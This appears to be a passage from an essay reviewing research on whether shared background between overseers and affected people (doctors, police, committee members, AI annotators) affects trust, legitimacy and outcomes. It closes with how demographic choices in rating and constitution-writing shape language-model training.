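One of Lee and Rich's interviewees thought doctors had treated her fairly because she had seen mainly Black or other minority doctors. *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2018) reports an experiment in Oakland, California, that tested a similar idea with patients who were offered care, including procedures that used needles.

The researchers recruited more than 1,300 Black men, mostly in barbershops, and gave them coupons for a free health check at a clinic the researchers had set up. About half of the men came, and they were poorer, in worse health and less likely to have a regular doctor than those who stayed away. At the clinic, a computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black and eight white or Asian American.

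The men made their choices twice. Each man was first alone in a room with a tablet, where he saw a large photograph of his doctor in a white coat and ticked the services he wanted from him. The doctor then came in, talked to him and encouraged him to have every service on the list, and the man could change his mind before the doctor began.

The photograph had no significant effect on any of the five services. The men seem to have paid attention to the tablet, since offering $10 for taking the flu vaccine raised the share who ticked it by 30 percentage points. After the conversation, take-up of the four screening tests was 18 percentage points higher among men with a Black doctor than among men with another doctor. The table shows the difference for each service.

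| Service | Extra uptake with a Black doctor, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 11 | 15% |
| Body mass index | 16 | 27% |
| Diabetes (finger prick) | 20 | 49% |
| Cholesterol (finger prick) | 26 | 71% |
| Flu vaccine (injection) | 10 | 56% |

The relative difference was largest for services that involved blood or a needle. Doctors of every race persuaded some men to have their blood pressure taken, but only Black doctors persuaded more men, on average, to accept the invasive services.

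Hundreds of men took part but only 14 doctors, so the results could reflect a few unusually persuasive doctors. Alsan and colleagues checked this by recalculating the results for all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors as "Black". The real labels produced one of the largest differences for the invasive services, but not an unusually large one for blood pressure or body mass index, so those two results could be chance. An effect of about 11 points remained after they dropped the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black doctor.

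### Why the conversation mattered

The researchers attribute the difference to communication. Men with a Black doctor were about 10 percentage points more likely to raise matters unrelated to the screening, and their doctors more often wrote notes about the men. One man said his doctor had talked him out of "the conspiracy theories" about the flu vaccine. When men turned down a service from a doctor of another race, they often said they would get it from their regular doctor instead.

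A separate survey of 1,490 Black and white men fits this account. When asked whether a Black, a white or an Asian doctor was the most qualified, respondents of both races picked the doctor of their own race about half the time. When asked which doctor would best understand their concerns, nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men picked the one of their own race.

Alsan and colleagues considered whether the Black doctors were simply better or tried harder. The Black doctors spent about four minutes longer with each patient, but mostly because they had more tests to carry out. In a later questionnaire, the other doctors were more likely to say that they could persuade patients to have tests. Twelve clinic visitors who turned out not to be Black accepted fewer invasive services from the Black doctors than from the others, though 12 people are too few to show much.

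The case that communication builds trust is good but indirect, because nobody recorded the consultations or varied how the doctors talked. The men may have talked more because they already trusted their doctor. The researchers also describe their results on communication as imprecise.

The Oakland result still counts against the simplest version of symbolic representation. In Miller and Keiser's study, a picture of Black police officers changed which option Black respondents said they preferred, but in Oakland a picture of a Black doctor had no significant effect on which services the men chose. A hospital might therefore gain little from naming a doctor who shares the patient's background in its letter, because the patient would be in the same position as the men who saw the picture on the tablet. If the doctor called the patient, told her what the AI had found and asked about her mother,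 the patient's position would be closer to that of the men in the second stage.

The advantage of having a Black doctor was larger for men who mistrusted medicine more, growing by about 5 percentage points for each step up a three-point scale of mistrust. In Huo and colleagues' workplace survey, by contrast, decent treatment by a supervisor of another ethnic group hardly affected employees who identified little with their employer. The two findings are compatible if people who distrust an institution will still listen to someone in it whom they don't regard as an outsider.

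The experiment is only a limited guide to oversight. The doctors had volunteered to spend their Saturdays on Black men's health, so the non-Black doctors were probably less prejudiced than most. All the doctors and patients were men. The doctors were also offering something free and useful, whereas an appeal reviewer often has to tell people that their appeal has failed. A man who takes a blood test because he likes his doctor might not accept a refusal from him.

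The men rated Black and non-Black doctors nearly the same, about 4.8 out of 5 on average, and 99% said they would recommend their doctor to a friend. A hospital that relied on satisfaction forms would have missed the effect of the doctor's race.

### Laypeople, doctors and a mention of past injustice

The United States has too few Black doctors for most Black patients to see one. Marcella Alsan, who co-led the Oakland experiment, and Sarah Eichmeyer therefore looked for substitutes for Black doctors. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (Alsan and Eichmeyer, 2024), they tested short online videos on 2,893 Black and white men who had no college education and had not yet had that season's flu vaccine.

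Ten actors, five Black and five white, read the same 40-second script about the vaccine. They wore a white coat and stethoscope to play a doctor, or a white short-sleeved shirt to play a layperson. Black respondents saw a Black doctor, a Black layperson, a white doctor, or a white doctor who added that "there may have been times when the medical community broke your trust".

The table shows the results for Black respondents. Ratings are in standard deviations, and intentions are on a scale from 0 to 1.

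| Comparison | Rating of the messenger | Rating of the message | Intention to have the flu vaccine | Intention to have the COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black layperson instead of Black doctor | −0.54 | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| Black doctor instead of white doctor | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| White doctor with acknowledgement instead of without | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.14 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

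Respondents considered the layperson a much less qualified and trustworthy source of medical advice, but they remembered more of what he said and were more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after hearing him. Several weeks later, the share who reported that they or someone in their household had since received a flu vaccine was 15 percentage points higher among those who had watched the layperson than among those who had watched the Black doctor.

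The other two changes, sharing the respondent's race and acknowledging past injustice, made the message more popular by about the same amount, but neither significantly increased vaccination. If a hospital tested the three approaches with a feedback form, it would probably drop the layperson, even though that was the only approach that changed what people reported doing.

The follow-up result calls for some caution because many respondents didn't return for the second survey, although roughly equal shares dropped out of each group. The vaccinations are also mostly self-reported. The researchers handed out coupons for a free vaccine, but pharmacies recorded fewer than 1% of them as used, possibly because pharmacists billed the men's insurance instead.

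The approaches also worked on different groups of men. The Black doctor and the acknowledgement raised intentions to vaccinate mainly among men who had received a flu vaccine in the past two years. The layperson did best among men who had never received one, raising their intention to get one by 47%. An expert who shares people's background or makes such an acknowledgement may reassure those who are already fairly comfortable with medicine without persuading the most reluctant.

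This seems to contradict the Oakland result, where Black doctors did best with mistrustful men. But the Oakland doctors could answer questions, which a man in a video cannot do. If a shared background helps by making conversation easier, it should do little in a video. That doesn't explain why the layperson succeeded without a conversation. Alsan and Eichmeyer propose that people with little trust in medicine take a shortcut by judging whether the speaker seems trustworthy on vaccines in particular. A doctor may look like someone who works for insurers or drug companies as well as for patients. One respondent complained that the medical industry was "using mind games".

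Race is therefore only part of what people mean by someone like themselves. The same actors played the layperson and the Black doctor, and only their apparent education, class and employer changed. If a hospital hires a Black consultant from a wealthy suburb, its poorer Black patients may still see him as one of the hospital's people.

The acknowledgement was also very mild. It named no event or victim, and the speaker conceded only that something "may have" happened. The experiment doesn't show what a hospital could achieve by admitting a specific wrong and putting it right. It also doesn't show that laypeople should read scans, because encouraging someone to get a vaccine takes much less expertise than deciding whether an AI has missed a tumour.

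White respondents reacted about equally to Black and white doctors, but those who got a Black doctor were 2.3 percentage points more likely to abandon the survey, which could hide some hostility.

### Does a shared background lead to better care?

The evidence on whether people are better off with an overseer who shares their background is more contested than the evidence on whether they trust or listen to one. Alsan and colleagues estimated that Black doctors could close 19% of the gap in deaths from cardiovascular disease between Black and white men, but their model assumes that everyone with a worrying test result then gets proper treatment. They also cite a review of 30 observational studies that found the evidence on matching patients and doctors by race inconclusive.

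The most heated dispute is about newborn babies. In 2020, Brad Greenwood and three other researchers published an analysis of births in Florida between 1992 and 2015. Black babies died more often than white babies, but the gap was about half as large when the doctor in charge was Black. Newspapers and medical organisations widely repeated the finding, and Alsan and Eichmeyer cite it as evidence that having a doctor of the same race can improve patients' health.

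In 2024, George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalysed the same births and accounted for whether a baby weighed less than 1,500 grams. Babies that small are far more likely to die, and the Black babies among them were more likely to have a white doctor. Once they compared babies of similar risk, the apparent benefit of a Black doctor shrank to nearly nothing and was no longer statistically significant.

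The reanalysis is more convincing than the original study, which did not fully adjust for very low birth weight, an obvious cause of death, and did not assign doctors to babies at random. The reanalysis doesn't refute the Oakland experiment, which did assign doctors at random and measured something else. A newborn can't decide whether to trust a doctor, so if a shared race had helped the babies, it would have had to do so through what the doctors did or how they dealt with the parents.

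### Do more Black officers change policing?

Results from policing are more encouraging, but they vary widely. Alston and Owens review studies in which the share of Black people among those arrested fell after police departments were ordered to hire more Black officers. In other studies they cite, Black and Hispanic officers treated people less punitively than white male officers did, and Black officers responding to emergency calls used force less often.

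Chang also cites conflicting studies. Some found that more diverse police forces drew fewer complaints and searched fewer members of minorities. Others found that hiring more Black officers had no significant effect, and at least one found worse outcomes for Black communities. The effect may depend on how many minority officers a force has, since a few in a large force may feel pressure to behave like everyone else. It also depends on rules. In one study, Black officers used severe force less often against Black citizens, but shared race made less difference where the rules gave officers less discretion.

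That last result bears directly on AI oversight, because an overseer can only act on what she knows about a community if she has the power to depart from the AI's recommendation. If a welfare office recruited caseworkers from the neighbourhoods it serves but required them to confirm every fraud alert unless a claimant produced a particular document, claimants would get the same decisions as from any other caseworker.

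Chang's own study suggests that even officers with discretion don't use it consistently. It examined traffic stops by about 1,500 Florida Highway Patrol officers in 2016. Black and Hispanic officers were less likely to ticket drivers of their own group. But they were more likely to ticket a driver of their own group if they had ticketed the previous driver, and this effect grew with the number of tickets they had given in their last five stops. Having more Black and Hispanic colleagues did not remove the effect.

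Chang's explanation is that handing out penalties is unpleasant and makes officers think of themselves as police first and members of their community second. This is partly guesswork, because the traffic records don't show what officers felt. An officer might also write many tickets in a row because he is working on a dangerous road that day. If Chang is right, the job can weaken the sympathy that made someone seem a good choice for it. Something similar may happen to a caseworker who spends her mornings confirming an AI's fraud alerts.

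## Who should sit on an oversight body?

A patient who has a scan deals with one doctor at most, but a hospital's decision to buy an AI system affects everyone whose scans it will read. The hospital can leave that decision to a committee, which has room for a radiologist as well as someone from the patient's neighbourhood. Welfare offices and social media companies can do the same. Whoever sets up the committee has to decide how many seats to give to experts, officials, politicians, ordinary citizens and people the system affects, and what the members may do.

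### Answering to citizens

Scholars of public administration distinguish account givers, who must explain and justify a decision, from account holders, who question them and judge the explanation. A welfare office that uses AI to flag claims might have to answer to a minister, a panel of statisticians or the public.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the hiring experiment, varied both roles in a vignette experiment in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*. They paired each of three account givers (the AI system itself, the officials who operate it and the developers) with each of three account holders (political leaders, experts and citizens). Participants thought it more legitimate for humans to give the account than for the AI, and they preferred officials to developers. They considered citizens more legitimate account holders than political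 leaders or experts.

Brummel and de Blok (2024), in *Do political and social accountability arrangements increase citizens' legitimacy perceptions?*, found much the same about politicians in an experiment that gave a representative sample of 1,574 people scenarios about government organisations in the Netherlands. Respondents saw an organisation as more legitimate if it had to answer to citizens, but having to answer to politicians made no difference. Perhaps they already assumed that government organisations answer to politicians.

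The Dutch results were similar for people who got the decision they wanted and people who didn't, though accountability mattered slightly more to the second group. The difference seems larger when an AI decides. In three survey experiments with 1,135 people in China, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* found that accountability mattered most when people lost something because of an AI's decision. When they gained from it, they cared more about how well the AI worked. This is fairly good news for oversight bodies, because the people who lose from a decision are the ones they need to persuade.

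But the survey's respondents were citizens themselves, and may have favored the option "citizens" because they read it as "people like me". Citizens are also a much larger group than the people an AI system affects. A welfare office could answer to citizens by explaining its fraud alerts at a public meeting attended only by people who have never claimed a benefit.

### Experts or a jury of users?

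People may want officials to answer to citizens without wanting citizens to make the decisions themselves. The best direct comparisons come from content moderation, because social media companies have tried letting experts, users and algorithms decide which posts to remove.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 93 American Facebook users four posts, along with a decision to remove each post or leave it up. The researchers had looked for posts that divided opinion and picked the decisions at random. They told participants that each decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a "digital jury" of randomly selected users. Participants then answered five questions, such as whether they could trust the decision-maker and whether it should have the authority to decide, for a total score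 of 5 to 25 points.

The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm. It also scored 1.02 points higher than the contractor, but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences among the jury, the algorithm and the contractor. The researchers had expected the jury to do best, because juries have democratic credentials and little connection to the company. At the end, participants compared the four directly.

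| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but a third trusted it least. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% that nobody would vet them properly. Some participants also criticized the experts, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?" Few people mentioned independence from Facebook as a reason to prefer either panel.

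Participants' agreement with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. Pan and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale, and each step up was associated with a legitimacy score 1.87 points higher, slightly more than the largest gap between any two decision-makers. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 7.4 points. One of the five legitimacy questions asked how satisfied participants were with this particular decision, so the score partly measured agreement, but the results for the other questions were consistent with the total.

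When participants disliked a decision, they rated the expert panel lower by about as much as they did the other bodies, although a sample of 93 people is too small to rule out a modest difference.

### How to make a lay jury acceptable

Participants in that experiment had little reason to be impressed by the jury, because they knew little about it except that its members were users. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested better juries on 3,000 American adults. Each respondent judged 20 panels that would decide whether posts were harmfully misleading. Respondents had to suppose that they disagreed with a panel's decision, which makes this a harder test than most. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, some calculated from the researchers' statistical model. Panel members did not discuss the posts with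 each other unless noted.

| Who decides | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| 3 experts on the subject, with discussion | 4.33 |
| 30 laypeople who represent the country, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.21 |
| 3 experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| 30 laypeople balanced by political party, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.15 |
| 3 professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| 3 journalists | 3.72 |
| 3 laypeople balanced by political party | 3.61 |
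| 3 laypeople who represent the country | 3.45 |
| 3 users of the platform | 3.15 |
| An algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Respondents rated a decision by the head of the company as no more legitimate than a coin flip. They rated three ordinary users well below three experts, as in the Facebook study. But they rated a larger jury whose members had passed a test of news knowledge and talked to each other as highly as experts who didn't talk, and slightly below experts who did. When respondents instead chose between two panels, they picked the best lay juries about 67% of the time and the best expert panel 66%.

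Lay juries of thirty did better than juries of three, but increasing their size to 3,000 brought no further improvement. The researchers never tested an expert panel with more than three members, so the lay juries' success may be partly due to their larger size.

The average does not show that Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite. Yet Republicans also rated lay juries higher when the jurors had to pass a knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans distrust the experts because of who they are, not because they think expertise is useless. The patient with the scan may well likewise want people on the committee who understand tumours, as long as they are not the doctors who ignored her mother.

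Neither study shows whether she would. Pan and colleagues had about three Black participants, and Martel and colleagues compared parties rather than racial groups.

### Does a balanced panel make a bad decision acceptable?

The evidence on panels is clearest for gender. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans read a made-up newspaper article about a committee of eight state legislators. The committee was either all male or gender-balanced, and it either raised or lowered the penalties for sexual harassment.

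Respondents thought the process was fairer when the committee was gender-balanced, whatever it decided. They also trusted the institutions more and were more willing to go along with the decision. This was true of women and men, and of Republicans and Democrats. Other respondents, who read about penalties for mistreating farm animals, also preferred the balanced committee's process. The women on that committee were unlikely to know more about the subject because they were women, so respondents seem to have valued their presence for its own sake.

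The committee's make-up, however, affected how legitimate people found the decision itself only when the committee lowered the penalties, not when it raised them. People found the lower penalties more legitimate if women had taken part in the decision, and this effect was especially strong among men. The research article *All Male Panels?* concludes that women's equal presence "legitimizes decisions that go against women's interests".

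Men may have assumed that a decision couldn't be so bad for women if women had helped to make it. That is sometimes reasonable, but an institution can exploit it. Suppose a hospital keeps using an AI that misses more cancers on dark skin, and half of the committee that approved it is Black. If people react as they did to the harassment committee, the committee's make-up would most reassure white patients, who have the least to lose.

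In *The Legitimacy of Representation*, a Norwegian survey experiment, Arnesen and Peters (2017) found that people were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves, and from a group whose members were chosen for their expertise. People also found unfavourable decisions easier to accept when the group resembled them. When asked directly, members of traditionally less advantaged groups tended to value this resemblance more than other citizens did.

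Resemblance helped in Norway, but a jury of fellow users did badly on Facebook, perhaps because users of the same website don't necessarily feel alike. One Facebook participant objected to the jury because most users are middle-aged and "not people like me who are younger". In Norway, people gave credit for both resemblance and expertise, which suggests that institutions needn't choose between them.

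All these studies measured what people said about fictional decisions. In Oakland, a photograph of a Black doctor had no detectable effect on which tests men chose, so a photograph of a balanced committee may change what people do less than these answers suggest.

### The case for reserved seats

A balanced committee of eight has several women on it, but institutions that want to include the people an AI system affects usually consider a smaller presence, such as one or two seats reserved for former patients or welfare claimants.

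One reason to do so is that these members would ask questions that others overlook. Some of Lee and Rich's mistrustful interviewees wanted to know how accurate a skin cancer AI was on darker skin. A dermatologist could ask that too, but a patient whose cancer the AI might miss has more reason to insist on an answer. She may also know things that the hospital's data leave out, such as why people in her neighbourhood stopped coming to appointments after a bad experience. And she can tell other patients what happened in meetings, and they may believe her more readily than the hospital's press office.

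An expert committee that leaves her out could lose support even if it reaches the same decisions it would have reached with her. In the survey experiment reported in *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy*, Rasmussen and Reher (2022) found that people saw decision-making as less legitimate when some interest groups were more involved than others. Policies that matched the views of the under-represented groups did not make up for the loss. People apparently care about who took part as well as whether they got what they wanted, though the study concerned lobbying and not AI.

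### Objections and replies

One person cannot speak for a whole group. Lee and Rich's Black interviewees disagreed about whether an AI could be biased. A committee with one Black member would hear only one of these views and might mistake it for the view of Black patients in general. People with the time and confidence to sit on committees may also differ from the rest of their group in education and income, which could reduce trust in the committee. *(Not) one of us*, a British study of politicians who attended private or state schools, links the overrepresentation of elites in politics to lower trust.

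It helps to be more modest about what the seat is for. The political theorist Mark Brown finds that writing about citizen panels often refers to representation in vague and conflicting ways, and the same vagueness does harm on oversight bodies. A former patient can point out a problem without claiming to consent on behalf of all patients. If two or three members come from the same group, they can disagree in front of the committee, which makes it harder to treat any one of them as the group's voice. The institution can also choose members for their experience, such as having been falsely flagged for fraud, instead of using race as a stand-in for it.

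A more worrying objection is that the institution may co-opt the member, either by winning her over or by using her presence to win acceptance for decisions she opposed. She can be won over without a bribe, as she gets to know the managers, learns how tight the budget is and starts to find their compromises reasonable. Chang's Florida study suggests that a job can wear down an officer's sympathy for his own group, and committee work might do the same. The harassment experiment shows why an institution would gain from having her there even if she changed nothing.

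Fixed terms, pay from an outside source and a right to publish a dissent would make a woman on the panel harder to co-opt. The right to dissent seems the most useful, because the institution can't easily claim she supports a decision she has publicly attacked. Researchers could usefully test whether a balanced panel still reassures people once they learn that its women voted against the decision. She could also avoid co-optation by refusing the seat, but then nobody on the panel would have her reasons to object.

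The third worry is that each seat for a layperson is one fewer for an expert. For some tasks this is a serious loss, and the content moderation studies suggest that the public would mind. A former patient shouldn't replace the radiologist who judges whether the AI missed a tumour. But an oversight committee also has to decide, for example, how many needless biopsies of healthy people it will accept to find one more cancer. A radiologist can estimate the numbers, but she isn't trained to judge which trade-off patients should accept. Pan and colleagues suggest adding an expert to a lay jury to help it deliberate. A committee could also train its lay members, which might improve people's opinions of it, as the knowledge test did for lay juries.

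### Advice, veto and appointment

How well these replies work depends on what the members can do, which varies considerably between the designs in this section. The powers shown here are the usual ones for each design.

| Design | Advice | Veto | Appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability to citizens | Citizens can question and criticise | None | None |
| Jury of users | Not needed, because it decides individual cases | Over individual cases, not over the system | Members chosen by lot |
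| Expert panel | May recommend changes to the rules | Over the cases it decides | Often in the company's hands |
| Reserved seat | Yes, usually with one vote | Only if the rules grant one | By the institution or by the group |
| Right to nominate a member | Through the nominee | Only if the nominee has one | Yes |

The power to advise is easier to grant than other powers, and easier to ignore. Meijer and Schillemans, in *Fictional Citizens and Real Effects*, found that Dutch public services increasingly answer to citizens in various ways. But the agencies disagree about what these arrangements are for. *Stakeholder involvement as a form of accountability?*, based on interviews with 25 people at nine Dutch agencies, identified five views of how client councils and user panels hold an agency to account.

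A vote on an oversight body can give a member little influence over its decisions. Suppose a committee of eight needs five votes to approve an AI system, and one seat is reserved for a former patient. Her vote changes the result only if exactly four of the other seven members approve. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of approving, this happens in about 2% of decisions. In the rest, she can influence the outcome only by changing someone's mind.

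A veto would let the representative of patients with darker skin on a hospital committee stop an AI system every time, but it would matter much more whether she can speak for the group. If she only advises, her mistakes do little harm because the other members can overrule her. With a veto, she could block an AI that finds more tumours in people like her, who might never have agreed to let her decide. One possible compromise is a temporary veto, which would let her delay approval until the hospital publishes the AI's accuracy on darker skin. The committee would then vote as usual.

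Letting affected people appoint a member gets less attention than giving them a seat, although it better addresses the objection about expertise. Patients who distrust the hospital's radiologists could appoint a radiologist from elsewhere. The committee would lose no expertise, and the hospital could not replace her with someone more agreeable. This would suit people who want better decisions but don't particularly want to attend the meetings.

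The experiments on content moderation and on all-male panels don't show which of these powers people value, because they varied who sat on the panel but not its power over the decision. A respondent who prefers a balanced panel might accept one that could only give advice, or might find it insulting.

Patients in a city have no electoral roll of their own, so someone has to decide which patients' association may nominate members. If the hospital decides, it keeps much of the power of appointment.

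## Whose judgments train AI models, and who accepts them?

Before an oversight committee reviews an AI system, many people have already judged what it should say. Developers choose these people, and patients or welfare claimants rarely learn who they were. Suppose the patient with the scan asks a chatbot how to get the hospital to take her seriously. It might advise her to insist on a second opinion or to stay calm and polite, depending partly on which replies those people preferred during training.

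### From a judgment to a reply

A common way to train a language model on human judgments has four steps:

1. The developer writes down how the model should behave. According to *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, developers have roughly agreed on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The Anthropic researchers who proposed these criteria chose them partly because they are "simple and memorable".
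2. Annotators, people paid to judge examples, rate the model's replies or pick the better of two.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The score it gives to a reply is the reward signal.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores.

Anthropic developed a variant called Constitutional AI, in which a model replaces many of the human ratings by judging replies against a list of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. That seems right, but a principle like "don't be demeaning" doesn't settle which replies are demeaning, and people disagree about that.

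### How a group with 15% of the ratings loses

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient to stay calm and polite so that the staff will want to help her. The developer asks 100 annotators whether this reply is demeaning. Fifteen belong to a group whose complaints of pain are often dismissed by doctors, and all fifteen say yes. The other 85 say no. If the developer goes by majority vote, the reply counts as acceptable. To change that, the fifteen would need 36 of the other annotators to agree with them.

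Developers often use far fewer than 100 annotators per item. If they draw five at random from a large pool in which the group makes up 15%, about 44% of panels will include nobody from the group, and fewer than 3% will have a majority from it.

The developer could skip the vote and train the reward model on every judgment. The usual formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the replies' scores. If 85% prefer "stay calm" to "insist on a second opinion", the gap between the scores is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The gap would be larger if the preference were unanimous, so the dissent does affect the scores. But "stay calm" still scores higher, and training pushes the model towards it. The scores also don't show that the dissenters were the people the reply was about.

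Keeping raters' disagreement in the training data can improve a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings of language model replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. When they trained models on these ratings, preserving disagreement reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no question. One possible reason is that a majority vote gives the same label to a reply that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody does.

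### Do annotators' backgrounds change their ratings?

Real differences between groups are much smaller than in the example, which assumes that members of the group agree with each other and with nobody else. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 annotators in 30 groups of similar size, each defined by a combination of gender, age and ethnicity. The annotators judged 1,000 AI-generated images along with their prompts, rating how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it.

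The table shows the probability that an annotator from the first group gives a higher harm rating than one from the second. A value of 0.50 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These gaps are modest, but they can change the result for particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety check by repeatedly drawing five annotators from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that the group was likely to flag as unsafe and the others were likely to pass. Among the 450 images in the bias category, which covers hate and stereotypes, they found 24 to 28 such images (about 5% or 6%) each for South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators. White annotators missed 17 bias images that the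 others flagged.

This share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately picked images that had divided an earlier panel of annotators trained in safety policy. That panel often passed bias images that the new annotators considered harmful, but the researchers didn't know the panel members' backgrounds, so the difference could be due to the panel's training. The study used images, and text might divide people differently.

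Two studies of text provide weaker evidence that judgments differ by background. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) examined a set of chatbot conversations, each with about 123 safety ratings. The annotators agreed with one another as little as those who judged the images (0.24 in both cases, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but their demographics only weakly predicted their ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 annotators, mostly from the United States and Britain, chose between possible actions in everyday situations. Their preferences were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. The researchers did not break down the results by ethnicity, which mattered most for the images.

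Background therefore seems to matter mainly for some kinds of content, especially bias, while much of the disagreement is between individuals. In the image study, Black annotators agreed with each other only about 12% more than they agreed with everyone else, though the figure was 39% for Black annotators aged 18–27. One Black annotator on a panel therefore cannot speak for all Black users.

### Choosing the jury

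*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that makes the choice of judges explicit. The method starts with a dataset that shows who gave each rating. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system fills those seats at random from the matching annotators, predicts how each would rate a new example, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result.

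On a jury of twelve, the group in the example would get about two seats in proportion to its 15% of the ratings, but the developer could give it seven. If the system predicts that all seven will object to "stay calm" and nobody else will, the reply now counts as demeaning, even though the ratings haven't changed.

Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose their own juries for a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories such as toxic or acceptable. The practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications. A developer could use the same idea to produce a reward signal for a chatbot.

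These juries consist of predictions, so their members cannot hear each other and change their minds, as members of the digital juries for Facebook posts could. The predictions may also be poor. When Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small language model to rate images as a member of a given group would, its ratings correlated only weakly with those of real members (about 0.23). Jury learning should predict better because it learns from each annotator's own ratings, but it will predict poorly for a group that has few annotators in the dataset.

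The method's main advantage is that outsiders can see and criticise the choice of whose judgments count. A developer who takes a majority vote also makes that choice, but may never notice doing so. If the developer publishes how the seats are allocated, outsiders can object to a specific number, such as seven seats out of twelve.

### Asking communities for rules

A developer can see from a rating that someone dislikes a reply, but not why. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why by holding a series of discussions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States. Participants discussed language model outputs and what they wanted from AI systems, and the researchers used these discussions to identify rules for how a model should behave.

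In such a discussion, someone might explain that doctors told her to "stay calm" while they ignored her symptoms. Others might say they would welcome advice on tone if the chatbot also told them how to complain. The resulting rule might be to explain a patient's options before commenting on her manner, which is more useful to a developer than fifteen votes against one reply. Because each group talks separately, the rest of the population can't outvote it at this stage.

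Communities could still be outvoted later. Bergman and colleagues offer a way to learn what communities want, but they do not offer a retrained model. A developer who used the rules would have to decide what to do when two communities disagree, or when most users dislike a rule that one community considers essential.

### Voting on a constitution

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on public input. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on those of others. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a list of principles, and used Constitutional AI to train the model on the list. They compared this model with one trained on principles written by Anthropic.

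The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, including race and disability, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. So a principle with majority support can benefit minorities, at least when the principle is that a model shouldn't stereotype anyone.

It may work less well for a concern most people don't share or have never thought about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose govern everyone. If only the fifteen annotators in the example cared how a chatbot talks to patients in pain, a statement about it might never get enough votes.

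Even if a principle wins the vote, the model may not follow it. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions for AI models, noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained in this way follows any specific principle. The lower bias results from the whole list, so a participant can't tell whether her own statement made a difference.

The trained model was a research project, but Anthropic used one principle from the public's list, about respecting disability rights, in the Claude 3 models it released in 2024. Participants therefore influenced a model that millions of people used, though Anthropic chose which principle to take.

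### Public input to the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views. Around a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the rankings. Participants didn't comment on the Spec itself. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

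The average would still be 80% if 85% of participants agreed 84% of the time and the other 15% agreed only 57% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking also depends on how one of its own models interprets the Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent.

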